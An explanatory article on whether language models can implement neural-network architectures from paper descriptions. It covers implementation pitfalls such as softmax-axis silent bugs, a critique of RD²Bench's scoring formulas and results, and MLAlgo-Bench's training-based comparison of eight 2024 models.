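# Can language models implement machine-learning architectures from a paper's description?

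## What it takes to turn a paper's description into a working model

Machine-learning researchers usually present a new neural network in a paper. If they don't release code, someone has to write the program from the paper's description before others can use the network. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, already write a lot of software. Several research groups have therefore built benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring, to test whether a language model can correctly implement a network from its description.

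People find the job hard too. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026) recount in *Position* that the researcher Edward Raff tried to reimplement 255 papers without looking at the authors' code. He succeeded with 63.5% of them, counting a paper as replicated when at least 75% of its claims held up. When the original authors helped, the rate rose to 85%. Those figures cover whole papers, including experiments, so they overstate how often the network itself is the obstacle. The higher rate with the authors' help still suggests that papers leave out details their authors know.

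### From page to program

A neural network is built from layers. Each layer takes in numbers, performs one step of computation on them, usually using adjustable numbers called weights, and passes on the result. The network's architecture is its layers, how they connect and what each computes. The numbers passed between layers are held in tensors, which are arrays with a fixed shape. For example, a batch of 32 sentences, each 20 words long, with 512 numbers representing each word, is a tensor of shape 32 × 20 × 512. Running an input through all the layers once is called a forward pass. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them on data to produce the trained weights. Many researchers write their networks in PyTorch, a Python library that supplies common layers ready-made. The PyTorch tutorial *Build the Neural Network* (2021) describes a network as a module that consists of other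 modules, so coding an architecture mostly means defining modules and nesting them.

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the Transformer architecture underlying today's language models, shows what a paper typically provides. The text describes one half of the network as a stack of six identical layers, each with two sub-layers. Equations define what the sub-layers compute, and diagrams show how everything connects. The paper also lists the hyperparameters, the numbers a designer picks by hand. These include 512 numbers per word, eight parallel attention "heads" of 64 numbers each, and a learning rate that climbs for 4,000 steps and then falls.

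That description is careful by the standards of the field. Even so, Harvard NLP (2018), a university research group, reported a common view that the Transformer was "quite difficult to implement correctly", and published a line-by-line version in about 400 lines of PyTorch. The code is a good example of what a programmer has to decide.

Vaswani and colleagues add each sub-layer's output to its input and then normalise, which means rescaling each word's numbers to a standard mean and spread. Harvard NLP normalises first, for simplicity, according to a comment in its code. The group took its initialisation, the rule for choosing the random starting weights, from the original authors' program, and marked it with the comment "This was important from their code". In the paper's attention equations, the input is only multiplied by a matrix, whereas PyTorch's standard linear layer also adds a learned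 constant to each output unless the programmer switches it off. Harvard NLP left it on, so every attention layer has 2,048 weights that are not in the equations.

Normalisation can introduce a small error, because PyTorch's standard-deviation function divides by n − 1 while its normalisation layer divides by n. With 512 numbers per word, the two results differ by about 0.1%. Reshaping a tensor can introduce a larger error. To split 512 numbers into eight heads of 64, the program must first split the tensor's last axis and then swap two axes. If a programmer reshapes the tensor to its final shape in one step, the shape will be right, but its positions will hold numbers from the wrong words.

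Authors state some requirements outright and leave others to library defaults, the code of earlier papers they cite and the conventions of the field. *ReproAgent* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) calls this the split-specification problem. Hicsonmez and colleagues point out that page limits make it worse, because some details end up only in the code.

### One layer, coded twice

An attention layer lets each element of a sequence collect information from the others. Every element has a query, a key and a value. The layer scores each query against each key, turns the scores into weights and returns, for each query, a weighted sum of the values. Vaswani and colleagues write it as

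Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d_k is the length of a key. The softmax function replaces each score x by eˣ and divides by a total, so that the results are positive and sum to 1. The equation leaves open which total. The scores form a grid with a row for each query and a column for each key, and one can divide by the total of the row or of the column. The surrounding prose settles the matter, since it speaks of weights on the values for a given query, which means rows. In PyTorch the choice is a single argument:

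```python
def attention(q, k, v):
    scores = q @ k.T / math.sqrt(k.shape[-1])
    weights = torch.softmax(scores, dim=1)   # version A: over the keys
  # weights = torch.softmax(scores, dim=0)   # version B: over the queries
    return weights @ v
```

Suppose the queries are 1.10 and 0, the keys are 1 and 0, and the values are (4, 0) and (0, 8). Each key has one dimension, so dividing by √d_k changes nothing. The first query scores 1.10 against the first key, and the other three scores are 0. Since e to the power 1.10 is about 3 and e⁰ is 1, the exponentials are 3 and 1 in the first row and 1 and 1 in the second before the softmax normalizes them.

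| | Version A (over the keys) | Version B (over the queries) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights for query 1 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.75, 0.50 |
| Weights for query 2 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.25, 0.50 |
| Output for query 1 | (3, 2) | (3, 4) |
| Output for query 2 | (2, 4) | (1, 4) |

Both versions run and return a 2 × 2 tensor, but two of the four output numbers differ. The programmer gets no warning because the softmax output has the same shape as its input whichever axis is chosen, as PyTorch's *Softmax* documentation shows. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) uses the term "silent bug" for faults in a library that produce wrong outputs or gradients without raising an error. Version B has the same kind of fault, but in code that calls the library.

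Running the softmax over the queries is a mistake in a Transformer, but some architectures require it. *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello et al., 2020) describes a layer that sorts the features of an image into "slots", ideally one per object. The slots act as the queries, and the softmax runs over them so that they compete for each piece of the image. The layer then rescales each slot's weights to sum to 1. With the numbers above, the weights are 0.6 and 0.4 for the first slot and one third and two thirds for the second, so the outputs are (2.4, 3.2) and (1.33, 5.33). These differ from the outputs of both earlier versions but have the same shape. The paper's pseudocode names the axis, but a programmer or language model that writes attention from habit will still produce version A.

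### Five meanings of "it works"

When someone reports that a language model has implemented an architecture, the claim can mean any of five things.

1. The code runs: it completes a forward pass without an error. The share of attempts that get this far is the execution rate.
2. The shapes match: the output tensor has the dimensions it should have.
3. The values match: given the same input and the same weights, the code returns the same numbers as a reference implementation, which is code that the testers take as correct, usually the paper authors' own or a library version.
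4. The network trains to similar performance: after training, it scores about as well as the original.
5. The code follows the paper: each part computes what the authors specify.

Code can run and still produce output of the wrong shape. A Transformer layer that returns only one of its eight heads gives 64 numbers per word where the next step needs 512. The layer runs on its own, and the error appears only when the program adds the result to the layer's input. Some shape errors don't appear even then, because PyTorch silently expands an axis of length 1 to the length of the matching axis in the other tensor.

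Versions A and B show that checking the output's shape is not enough. Comparing values catches the error in version B, provided the testers choose their inputs well. If all four scores in the example were equal, both versions would give every weight as 0.5 and return (2, 4) twice, so a tester who tried only that input would pass version B. Benchmarks therefore run several test cases, often as hidden tests, which the model cannot see while it writes the code. Execution accuracy is the share of tasks in which the code gives the reference output on every test case. The testers must also decide how far an output may differ from the reference. Too strict a tolerance would fail the programmer who divided by n − 1 in the normalisation, which hardly anyone would call an error.

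Two implementations can produce matching values even if one of them won't train successfully. To compare them, a tester normally copies one set of weights into both, which overwrites the programmer's initialisation. The test therefore can't detect mistakes in initialisation, the step that Harvard NLP marked as important. It also can't detect mistakes in dropout, the random zeroing of some numbers during training, because testers switch it off to get repeatable outputs.

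Training the network catches more mistakes, but it is slow. Locatello and colleagues report that applying their layer's softmax over the wrong axis "significantly harms performance on both tasks", so a training run would expose that mistake. However, one of their standard runs took five and a half days on a single graphics processor. Results also vary with the random seed. Of five networks they trained with identical settings and different seeds, only one learned to put the background of the image in its own slot. A difference between two scores may therefore come from the seed rather than the code.

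A program can also perform well with a different architecture from the one it was meant to implement. "Attention Is All You Need" uses fixed sine waves to encode each word's position, but reports "nearly identical results" with learned values. A program with learned values would pass a performance test without matching the paper's main design. Version B could even look better than it should. In a Transformer that predicts the next word, dividing by column totals lets later words influence earlier predictions, so the network could score well in training by using information about the words it is supposed to predict.

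Reference implementations also depart from their papers, so the fifth meaning is not simply a stricter form of the third. ResNet-50, a standard network for classifying images, halves the width and height of the image at certain points. According to PyTorch's *resnet50* documentation, the library does this in a different layer from the original paper, so code that followed the paper exactly would fail a comparison with the library. NVIDIA reports that the altered version is about 0.5% more accurate and about 5% slower. The weights have the same shapes in both versions, so trained weights from one load into the other without an error.

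*SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collects 92 real mismatches of this sort between papers and public code. In one, the paper has a layer multiply each feature by a number σ and add a number μ, but the code first squeezes both numbers into the range from 0 to 1 with a sigmoid. For a feature of 3, with σ = 2 and μ = −1, the paper's formula gives 5 and the code gives about 2.91. Because the multiplier in the code is always between 0 and 1, multiplying by it can never amplify a feature or flip its sign. Other mismatches are steps that appear only in the code or only in the paper. Hyperparameters can also differ. *ReproBridge* (2026) records a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ in one paper and 10⁻³ in its official code.

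Judging the fifth meaning therefore requires reading the code against the paper. Benchmarks that do this break the paper into a rubric, a list of specific requirements, often arranged as a weighted tree. An LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's code, then checks each requirement. It looks for what Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *SA-Bench*, call semantic drift, where code runs but silently departs from what the paper specifies. These judges are fallible. The best models that Baumgärtner and Gurevych tested found 46.7% of the real mismatches, although a judge with a rubric has an easier task because the rubric lists what to check.

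### Programs that read papers

Attempts to automate this work predate general-purpose language models. In *DLPaper2Code*, Sethi, Sankaran and colleagues (2017) built a system that located the diagrams and tables in a paper, traced the boxes and arrows, and converted the resulting graph into code using hand-written templates for the Keras and Caffe libraries. On 216,000 diagrams the team had generated, the system found every layer and more than 93% of the connections. The team also ran it on 5,000 real papers, but had no correct code to check the results against. The system ignored the prose and equations and did not read hyperparameters from the diagrams, so it could not recover details such as the axis of a softmax.

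A language model can take in all of that text, but it usually works inside a scaffold, a program that gives it tools, steps and feedback. In RD-Agent's *General Model Copilot*, an open-source example, one component extracts the architecture from the paper, and a second writes PyTorch code, runs it on sample tensors and revises it until the shapes are right. Version B would pass that shape check. Benchmark scores reflect both the model and the scaffold, and the choice of scaffold can matter as much as the choice of model. On the same twenty papers, Gemini 3 Flash scored 19.3 out of 100 in a basic scaffold and 39.7 in the one that Hu and colleagues built for *ReproAgent*.

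Anyone can download the trained weights of an open-weight language model and run it on their own machines. A commercial, or closed, model is available only through its owner's service. The owner can change or withdraw it, which makes an old result hard to repeat.

A model may write a correct program from memory if its training data contained the solution, a problem called contamination. Harvard NLP's annotated Transformer has been on the public web since 2018, and a model trained on it can write a Transformer without reading the paper. Baumgärtner and Gurevych found that models were worse at spotting mismatches between papers and code when the papers were from outside their training data. Their study tested reading code, but the same concern applies to writing it, especially in benchmarks built from famous architectures.

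## Comparing tensors with a reference implementation in RD²Bench

In April 2024, Chen, Shen and colleagues at Microsoft Research Asia published *RD2Bench*, which includes a small, direct test of whether language models can build a network from its description. The team had language models code six published designs and compared the results with reference implementations tensor by tensor. The revised paper reports results for five language models. The benchmark's larger task, coding formulas from financial reports, does not involve architectures.

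### Six graph networks

All six designs are graph networks, which work on nodes joined by edges. In a molecule, for instance, the nodes are atoms and the edges can be chemical bonds. A typical layer combines each node's numbers with those of its neighbours. The models had to write in PyTorch and PyTorch Geometric (PyG), a library of ready-made parts for graph networks. The input includes one tensor with a row of features for each node and another with a column for each edge. The two entries in each column identify the nodes that the edge joins.

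Silent errors are as easy to make here as in attention. Suppose an edge runs from node A, whose feature is 1, to node B, whose feature is 5. Information should flow along the edge, so B should receive 1. If the programmer mixes up the two rows of the edge tensor, A receives 5 instead. The code still runs, and the output has the right shape.

| Design | What the code has to build | Label |
|---|---|---|
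| PMLP | A plain stack of linear layers in training, with a step that mixes in neighbours' numbers at test time | Easy |
| LINKX | A network that processes each node's features and its connections separately, then combines them | Easy |
| AntiSymmetric | A layer that subtracts a weight matrix's transpose from the matrix, to keep deep networks stable | Medium |
| GPSConv | A layer that combines messages from neighbours with attention over all nodes | Medium |
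| DirGNNConv | A layer with separate weights for incoming and outgoing edges | Medium |
| ViSNet | A network for molecules that uses the atoms' positions in space | Hard |

Chen and colleagues assigned the difficulty labels by hand, considering how complicated the computational graph (the chain of operations from input to output) and the tensor operations are, and how new the mechanism is. The easy designs are whole networks and the medium ones are single layers, so size was not the criterion.

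ViSNet is harder because each atom carries two kinds of information. Some of the atom's numbers stay the same when the molecule rotates, while others form vectors that must rotate with it. The code must compute directions from the atoms' positions, keep an extra tensor axis for the vectors' components, and let the two kinds of information influence each other while preserving how each behaves under rotation. A mistake in one of these steps can make the numbers wrong for every atom.

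Difficulty labels assigned by hand depend on who assigns them. In the finance task, Chen and colleagues rate the formula PB_ROE as easy. RD-Agent's *Benchmark*, a documentation page for Microsoft's open-source research tool, labels the same formula "Hard" in its sample data. Some later benchmarks, such as AutoExperiment, vary difficulty by removing more or less code. The hard level in RD²Bench contains only one task, ViSNet, so a model's "hard" score is its score on that task.

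### What the models had to work from

RD²Bench separates extraction from coding. In the extraction stage, software turns a PDF into text, and the language model picks out the methods and the details a programmer would need. Chen and colleagues then compare its answer with one that people prepared. They report an F1 score, which combines the share of extracted items that are correct with the share of correct items that the model found. GPT-4-turbo scored 0.81, Llama-2-70b 0.86 and Llama-3-70b 0.87.

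The extraction results combine network papers and financial reports into one figure per model, so they are weak evidence of how well models understand descriptions of architectures. Still, Llama-2-70b did slightly better than GPT-4-turbo at extraction and far worse at coding, so finding the method in the text was probably not Llama's main difficulty.

In the coding stage, the model gets a prepared summary instead of the paper. *RD-Agent*, Microsoft Research Asia's post introducing the tool, explains that researchers summarised each paper's implementation details in formulas and text. People had therefore already done much of the gathering of details from different parts of the paper. The coding scores measure how well a model turns a fairly clean specification into code, and leave out a good part of what makes implementing a paper difficult, including the split-specification problem.

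The finance task gives some idea of how much a specification's wording matters. GPT-4 kept using trading volume where a formula called for volatility, because the two data descriptions were similar. When the team added a more detailed description, more than 99% of its values were correct. Another formula used a function that the financial report named but didn't define. GPT-4 wrote an empty version of the function, with a comment asking the user to supply the real definition. Unfortunately, Chen and colleagues don't describe the errors in the network task in similar detail. A list of them would be more informative than the averages.

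The prompt for the network task includes a description of the input tensors. The model must write a single Python file without try-except blocks, which could hide a crash by letting the program continue after an error. According to the prompt, the model will receive error messages. However, Chen and colleagues describe 20 independent attempts with no human feedback, so the scores presumably reflect first drafts.

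### How the scoring works

To score an attempt, the evaluators feed random numbers from a bell curve through the reference implementation and record the tensor that each layer produces. They compare these with the tensors from the generated code, once for shape and once for values. The shape score for a layer is

S_shape = 1 / (1 + exp(Σⱼ |aⱼ − bⱼ| / d))

where aⱼ and bⱼ are the lengths of axis j in the two tensors, and d is the number of axes in whichever tensor has more. If one tensor has fewer axes, zeros fill the gaps. The value score has the same form:

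S_value = 1 / (1 + exp(Σⱼ |zⱼ − z*ⱼ| / d))

where zⱼ and z*ⱼ are corresponding numbers in the reference tensor and the generated one.

These formulas contain a mistake. When two tensors match perfectly, every difference is 0, exp(0) is 1, and the score is 1/2, which is the highest possible. But the results contain many scores of 1.00, so the evaluators must have computed something else. The simplest repair is to double the result. Removing the 1 from the denominator would also give a perfect match a score of 1, but it would score imperfect matches differently than doubling would. The published scores aren't enough to tell which repair is right.

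With doubling, the shape score falls to nearly 0 when errors are large, as it should. If a layer should return a 20 × 512 tensor but returns 20 × 64, the second axis is off by 448. Dividing by the number of axes, two, gives 224, and the score is practically 0. If the layer should return 100 × 1 but returns a plain list of 100 numbers, the difference is 1 and the score is about 0.76.

The second problem with the value formula is its definition of d. Chen and colleagues define d as the larger number of axes, which makes sense for comparing shapes, but for values one would expect to divide by how many numbers the tensor holds. The two attention layers from the previous section show the effect. The correct version, A, returned (3, 2) and (2, 4), while version B returned (3, 4) and (1, 4), so the four differences are 0, 2, 1 and 0.

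- Averaging over all four numbers gives 0.75 and, with doubling, a value score of 0.64.
- Adding up all four differences and dividing by the two axes gives 1.5 and a score of 0.36.
- Following the printed formula literally means stopping after two numbers, which gives 1 and a score of 0.54.

On every reading of the formula, version B gets full marks for shape and loses marks for values, as a tester would want. But the size of the penalty depends on a detail that the formula leaves unclear.

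Averaging is the most natural reading, and it makes the value score lenient. A programmer who divides by n − 1 instead of n when normalising 512 numbers would lose less than a thousandth of a point, which seems fair. But badly wrong code can also score well. Suppose a layer's correct outputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Code that returned only zeros would be off by about 0.80 on average and would score 0.62. If the correct outputs were all around 0.01, the same code would score 0.995. A middling value score therefore doesn't measure the share of the architecture that a model got right.

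Finally, the evaluators combine the layers into one score:

S_final = Σᵢ γⁱSᵢ / Σᵢ γⁱ

Here Sᵢ is the score of layer i, and γ is 1.1, so each layer counts 10% more than the one before it. If three layers score 1, 1 and 0, the result is (1.1 + 1.21) / (1.1 + 1.21 + 1.331), or about 0.63. If they score 0, 1 and 1 instead, the result is about 0.70.

In practice, a mistake in the first layer is likely to lower the score by more than that. The layer's wrong output becomes the next layer's input, so the values can be wrong all the way through the network. The same mistake in the last layer wouldn't affect the earlier layers' scores. Evaluators could avoid this by giving every generated layer the reference input, but the definition of the score doesn't include this step.

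The RD²Bench paper also doesn't explain how the evaluators gave both networks the same weights, or how they decided which layers correspond. One programmer might compute the queries, keys and values of an attention layer with three linear layers, and another with a single wide one. Both programs would be correct, but their intermediate tensors wouldn't correspond one to one.

### What the five models scored

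GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4-32k and GPT-3.5-turbo-16k are commercial models from OpenAI. Llama-2-70b and Llama-3-70b are open-weight models from Meta. The table averages Chen and colleagues' results over the designs at each level. Each cell gives the execution rate, the average shape score and the average value score.

| Model | Easy (2 designs) | Medium (3 designs) | Hard (ViSNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 100% / 1.00 / 0.93 | 85% / 0.69 / 0.63 | 45% / 0.29 / 0.09 |
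| GPT-4-32k | 100% / 0.95 / 0.95 | 78% / 0.58 / 0.63 | 45% / 0.21 / 0.09 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-16k | 100% / 0.68 / 0.55 | 52% / 0.32 / 0.23 | 5% / 0.03 / 0.00 |
| Llama-3-70b | 100% / 0.83 / 0.70 | 82% / 0.62 / 0.66 | 40% / 0.27 / 0.24 |
| Llama-2-70b | 45% / 0.33 / 0.35 | 0% / 0.00 / 0.00 | 0% / 0.00 / 0.00 |

Every model scored lower on designs labelled as harder. GPT-4-turbo's average value score fell from 0.93 to 0.63 and then to 0.09 as difficulty increased. On the easy designs, all the code from the three OpenAI models ran. On ViSNet, GPT-3.5 produced one running program in 20 attempts, while each of the GPT-4 models produced nine, so Chen and colleagues' statement that the three models had similar execution rates does not hold for that design.

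Among the easy designs, the models' scores differed more on LINKX than on PMLP. The average value scores on LINKX were 0.90 for GPT-4-32k, 0.85 for GPT-4-turbo, 0.65 for Llama-3-70b, 0.34 for GPT-3.5 and 0.15 for Llama-2-70b. On PMLP both GPT-4 models scored a perfect 1.00, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70b scored 0.75, and Llama-2-70b scored 0.55.

Llama-3-70b did far better than Llama-2-70b, the previous generation at the same size. None of Llama-2-70b's 80 attempts at the medium and hard designs ran. Llama-3-70b was about level with GPT-4-turbo on the medium designs, behind it on the easy ones, and had a higher average value score on ViSNet. The ViSNet result is too little evidence to conclude that Llama-3-70b was the better model for difficult architectures, since it involves one design and a difference of one running program, eight against nine.

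Averages mix good attempts with bad ones, so the best scores are also useful. Every model, including Llama-2-70b, got perfect shape and value scores at least once on each of the two easy designs. The next table gives each model's best shape and value scores on the other four designs, leaving out Llama-2-70b, which scored 0 on all of them.

| Design | GPT-4-turbo | GPT-4-32k | GPT-3.5-turbo-16k | Llama-3-70b |
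|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntiSymmetric | 0.73 / 0.88 | 0.66 / 0.88 | 0.61 / 0.22 | 0.71 / 0.88 |
| GPSConv | 0.65 / 1.00 | 0.65 / 0.72 | 0.45 / 0.42 | 0.65 / 1.00 |
| DirGNNConv | 0.86 / 0.94 | 0.82 / 0.91 | 0.71 / 0.42 | 0.84 / 0.91 |
| ViSNet | 0.37 / 0.49 | 0.37 / 0.49 | 0.16 / 0.40 | 0.33 / 0.42 |

No model fully matched the reference shapes on any medium or hard design. If success requires matching both the shapes and the values, all five models could build the two easy designs and none could build the other four, even with 20 tries. The averages make the models look better, but they are probably less reliable, because a partial score such as 0.63 lacks the clear meaning of a 1.00.

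The verdict may be too harsh, though. Three models from two companies had the same best shape score on GPSConv, 0.65, and the same best value score on AntiSymmetric, 0.88. Perhaps they all made the same mistake, or perhaps the reference implementation does something that the description didn't mention, in which case a model could have scored higher only by luck or from memory. Finding out which would require examining the generated programs.

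### Oddities in the averages

GPT-4-turbo's ViSNet results show that the averages don't count every crash as a zero. Nine of its 20 attempts ran, and the best shape score was 0.37. If the other 11 attempts had counted as zeros, the average could not have been higher than 0.17, but Chen and colleagues report 0.29. Most likely, they averaged only the attempts that ran.

Leaving crashes out of the averages overstates the performance of models whose code often crashes. Someone who wants a working network cares how likely an attempt is to succeed, counting crashes as failures. If the reported averages do leave out crashes, multiplying each average by the execution rate corrects for this. GPT-4-turbo's value score on the medium designs then falls from 0.63 to 0.54, and Llama-3-70b's falls from 0.66 to 0.54, which removes its small lead. On ViSNet, the two models' scores become 0.04 and 0.10, respectively.

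The easy designs seem to be scored differently. Of the five models' 20 average scores on them, 19 are multiples of 0.05, as they would be if each average came from 20 attempts scored either 0 or 1. This scoring appears to hold even for Llama-2-70b, whose code often crashed, so crashes probably did count as zeros on these designs. If so, 17 of GPT-4-turbo's 20 programs for LINKX returned the right values (a score of 0.85), as did three of Llama-2-70b's (0.15).

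GPT-3.5's best value score on ViSNet is 0.40 and its average is 0.00. No rule for averaging the same attempts could give both figures. A score of 0.40 among 20 attempts makes the average at least 0.02, even if the other 19 are zero. Only one attempt ran, so averaging over just the attempts that ran would give 0.40. Either one of the figures is wrong or they come from different sets of attempts.

On GPSConv, GPT-4-turbo's best value score is a perfect 1.00, but its best shape score is 0.65. This is surprising because matching values should imply matching shapes. The two scores may come from different attempts, but even the attempt with perfect values can't have scored above 0.65 on shape. The evaluators may have flattened each tensor into a list before comparing values, so that a 100 × 1 tensor and a list of 100 numbers would have identical values but different shapes. If so, adding or removing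 an axis of length 1 would have fixed some of the programs that failed on shape.

Reading the evaluation program would settle most of these questions. RD-Agent's benchmark documentation has instructions for running the finance task, including commands for its scoring and plotting scripts, but none for the network task. The paper's formulas are therefore the main public guide to how the network scores were calculated, but as printed they can't have produced those scores.

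None of this casts doubt on the broad pattern. Execution rates, which don't depend on the formulas, also fall from easy to hard designs. The differences between Llama-2-70b, GPT-3.5 and the GPT-4 models are too large for a change in averaging to reverse. Such a change could reverse small differences, such as the one between Llama-3-70b and GPT-4-turbo on the medium designs.

### Memory and the choice of tasks

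All six designs are available in PyG, the public library that the prompt tells the models to use, so contamination is a risk. A model might not even need to remember the code, because the prompt doesn't forbid importing the finished layer. A program that imported GPSConv and passed it the input could match the reference exactly without showing any understanding of the description.

The models seem to have rarely imported or accurately recalled the library's versions, since otherwise we would expect at least a few perfect shape scores on the medium designs. Partial recall is harder to rule out. For instance, a model may remember that GPSConv combines two kinds of layer and take the rest from the description.

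Memory could also explain part of the drop from easy to hard designs. LINKX, an easy design, dates from 2021, while the ViSNet paper appeared in a journal in January 2024, three months before the benchmark. Code for older designs has had more time to spread across the web and into training data. But age can't be the whole explanation, because the models did much better on PMLP, which appeared in 2023, than on GPSConv, which appeared a year earlier. A fairer test of difficulty would compare easy and hard designs of the same age, preferably published after the models' training data ended. Chen and colleagues could not make that comparison with only six designs.

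Testing a single family of architectures also limits how far the results generalize. Graph networks require some skills that other architectures don't, such as handling lists of edges, for which PyG has its own conventions. A model with little exposure to PyG could fail these tasks and still write a good image classifier. A model could also pass them and fail to implement an image or speech network, which may require operations that none of these six designs use.

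### From the benchmark to a tool

Microsoft later offered RD-Agent as a tool for the whole task, including reading the paper, which RD²Bench's coding stage leaves out. RD-Agent's documentation lists tables and time series as supported data types alongside graphs, so the tool has a wider scope than the benchmark.

The main difference is that RD-Agent revises its code. Microsoft's project description attributes this to the "limited ability of LLM in implementing at once". The company's coding method, Co-STEER, begins with simple tasks and applies what it learns from feedback to later ones. A system like this should do better than the first drafts in RD²Bench, at least on execution rates. More than half of GPT-4-turbo's ViSNet programs crashed, and error messages often show which line to fix.

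Wrong values are harder to repair this way, because someone implementing a new paper usually has no reference implementation to supply the correct numbers. The tool does try to make the code match the source text, but this depends on the language model detecting where its code departs from the description. A model that gets a formula wrong the first time may well get it wrong again. On GPT-4-turbo's ViSNet attempts, the average value score was much lower than the average shape score, so fixing crashes and shapes would leave the larger problem unsolved.

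RD²Bench tested language models from 2023 and early 2024 on the six network designs, and there appear to be no published results for newer models. Microsoft has since reported RD-Agent's performance with later OpenAI models, including o3 and GPT-4.1, but on a different benchmark, MLE-bench, which consists of 75 data-science competitions from the website Kaggle. Competitors there can choose any model that predicts well, so a good result doesn't require implementing a particular architecture.

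## Training the generated module in MLAlgo-Bench

*MLAlgo-Bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained each generated module and a reference implementation the same way, then compared how well they performed. RD²Bench instead compares the numbers that pass through a network. MLAlgo-Bench has 121 tasks that use this training comparison, plus 97 Kaggle competition tasks that don't test whether a model can build a given architecture.

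### Why the team gave up on raw papers

Wang and colleagues originally wanted to give the models real papers and use the code on the papers' GitHub pages as the reference, but their trials produced "no successful implementations". They attribute this to the papers, most of which they found too abstract and short on implementation details. They don't report how many papers they tried, which models they used or what would have counted as a success, so the trials are weak evidence of how well the models of the time could implement code from papers.

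The team turned to two sources with clearer explanations. It took 66 classical algorithms, such as decision trees and support vector machines, from the Python library scikit-learn. The other 55 tasks come from LabML, an educational website that explains deep-learning papers alongside working code. Many of these are variants of the Transformer, but some are optimizers (the rules that adjust a network's weights during training) rather than architectures.

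LabML's explanations are simpler than the papers they cover. Wang and colleagues separated the explanations from the code and rewrote them as instructions. A senior researcher then checked that each instruction was correct and covered every step of the algorithm. Rewriting and checking all the instructions in the benchmark took the team about 20 days. The instructions average 931 tokens (words or pieces of words) across all 121 tasks, which include both classical and deep-learning algorithms.

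As in RD²Bench, people had already gathered the details that a programmer would need, this time while referring to a working program. The best model passed almost half of the 121 tasks, but we can't tell how much the clearer, rewritten text helped, because the team had also switched to simpler methods.

### A Transformer with a limited attention span

The example that Wang and colleagues use to explain their procedure is a "Transformer with limited attention span". After describing the method, the instruction tells the model to write it from scratch with PyTorch and two numerical libraries. The main class must have the name `LLMTransformer` and contain three functions. `__init__` sets up the layers, `forward` runs the input through them, and `backward` works out how to change the weights. (PyTorch can normally derive the last of these by itself.)

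The fixed names let a test script use the code without anyone reading it. In simplified form, the script does this:

```python
candidate = LLMTransformer(heads, d_model, n)
reference = ReferenceTransformer(heads, d_model, n)
for network in (candidate, reference):
    fit(network, training_data, epochs, learning_rate)
compare(candidate, reference, test_data)
```

Both networks get the same settings, data, learning rate and number of passes through the data. If the generated code raises an error during training, the attempt fails.

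The team prints only the opening words of this instruction, and they could describe two designs. One is sliding-window attention, which saves computation by letting each word use only a fixed number of the words before it. The other is Transformer-XL. LabML's page *Transformer XL* applies the phrase "limited attention span" to the ordinary Transformer, which can use only the stretch of text it is processing. Transformer-XL extends that span by storing results from the previous stretch. The task may therefore require a shorter or longer span than usual.

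The paper prints more of another instruction, for an attention layer with linear biases (ALiBi). This layer handles word order by lowering attention scores as the distance between words grows, with a different slope for each head. The instruction includes the equation, the class name, the default dropout rate and the order of the axes in every input tensor. Someone implementing a layer from a research paper would often have to work out the axis order themselves.

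### From test results to scores

An attempt passes if the code runs and, after training, its performance is "comparable to the performance reference". Wang and colleagues give no number for "comparable". They also calculate a relative performance score, first placing each result on a scale from the worst to the best value one could expect:

normalised score = (score − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

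MLAlgo-Bench then divides the generated code's normalised score by the reference's and averages the ratios over the tasks that passed. For a classifier, the normalised score is 0 at the accuracy of random guessing and 1 at 100% accuracy. Suppose a module sorts images into ten classes, so guessing gives 10%. If the reference reaches 91% and the generated code 82%, their normalised scores are 0.9 and 0.8. The relative performance score is 0.8 / 0.9, or about 0.89.

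Relative time is the average of log(generated code's time / reference's time). Code as fast as the reference scores 0, faster code scores below 0, and code that takes twice as long scores 0.69 if the logarithm is natural. Time doesn't affect whether an attempt passes, unless the program runs so long that the script stops it.

### Pass rates of eight models from 2024

All eight models date from 2024. The numbers of tasks in the table follow from the pass rates.

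| Model | Type | Tasks passed (of 121) | Pass rate | Relative performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Commercial | 59 | 48.8% | 1.02 |
| GPT-4o | Commercial | 46 | 38.0% | 0.94 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | Open-weight | 42 | 34.7% | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Commercial | 33 | 27.3% | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | Open-weight | 31 | 25.6% | 0.97 |
| Qwen-Coder-2.5-7B | Open-weight | 23 | 19.0% | 0.97 |
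| Qwen-2.5-7B | Open-weight | 22 | 18.2% | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Open-weight | 17 | 14.0% | 0.75 |

Qwen-2.5-72B came close to GPT-4o and beat Llama-3.1-405B, which has more than five times as many weights. Wang and colleagues write that even successful code underperforms the reference implementations, but Claude's average of 1.02 is slightly above the references.

The average score covers only programs that passed, so Llama-3.1-8B's average of 0.75 suggests that the team interpreted "comparable" loosely. In the ten-class example, a score of 0.75 would mean about 71% accuracy against the reference's 91%.

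The pass rates combine classical algorithms and deep learning. Wang and colleagues report separate results for only two models, both of which did worse on deep learning. Qwen-2.5-72B passed 28 of the 66 classical tasks (42.4%) and 14 of the 55 deep-learning tasks (25.5%). GPT-4o-mini passed 20 (30.3%) and 13 (23.6%). If Claude's pass rate fell by a similar proportion, Claude would have passed around 36–42% of the deep-learning tasks, but that is a guess.

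Later models do better at a related test. In *ARBench*, Liu, Ma and colleagues had models write 300 machine-learning functions from scratch and checked the output values. OpenAI's o4-mini, released in 2025, solved 66.3%, and Llama-3.1-405B solved 42.3%. However, most of the functions are not network architectures, and o4-mini solved fewer than 30% of the hard ones.

### Where the code broke

Wang and colleagues also sorted Qwen-2.5-72B's errors by type. Mathematical errors, mostly mismatched dimensions in matrix operations, made up 48.1%. In another 13.0%, the code lacked a required function or had the wrong inputs or outputs, and in 7.4% the program ran out of time. The rest included wrong data types and calls to functions that didn't exist.

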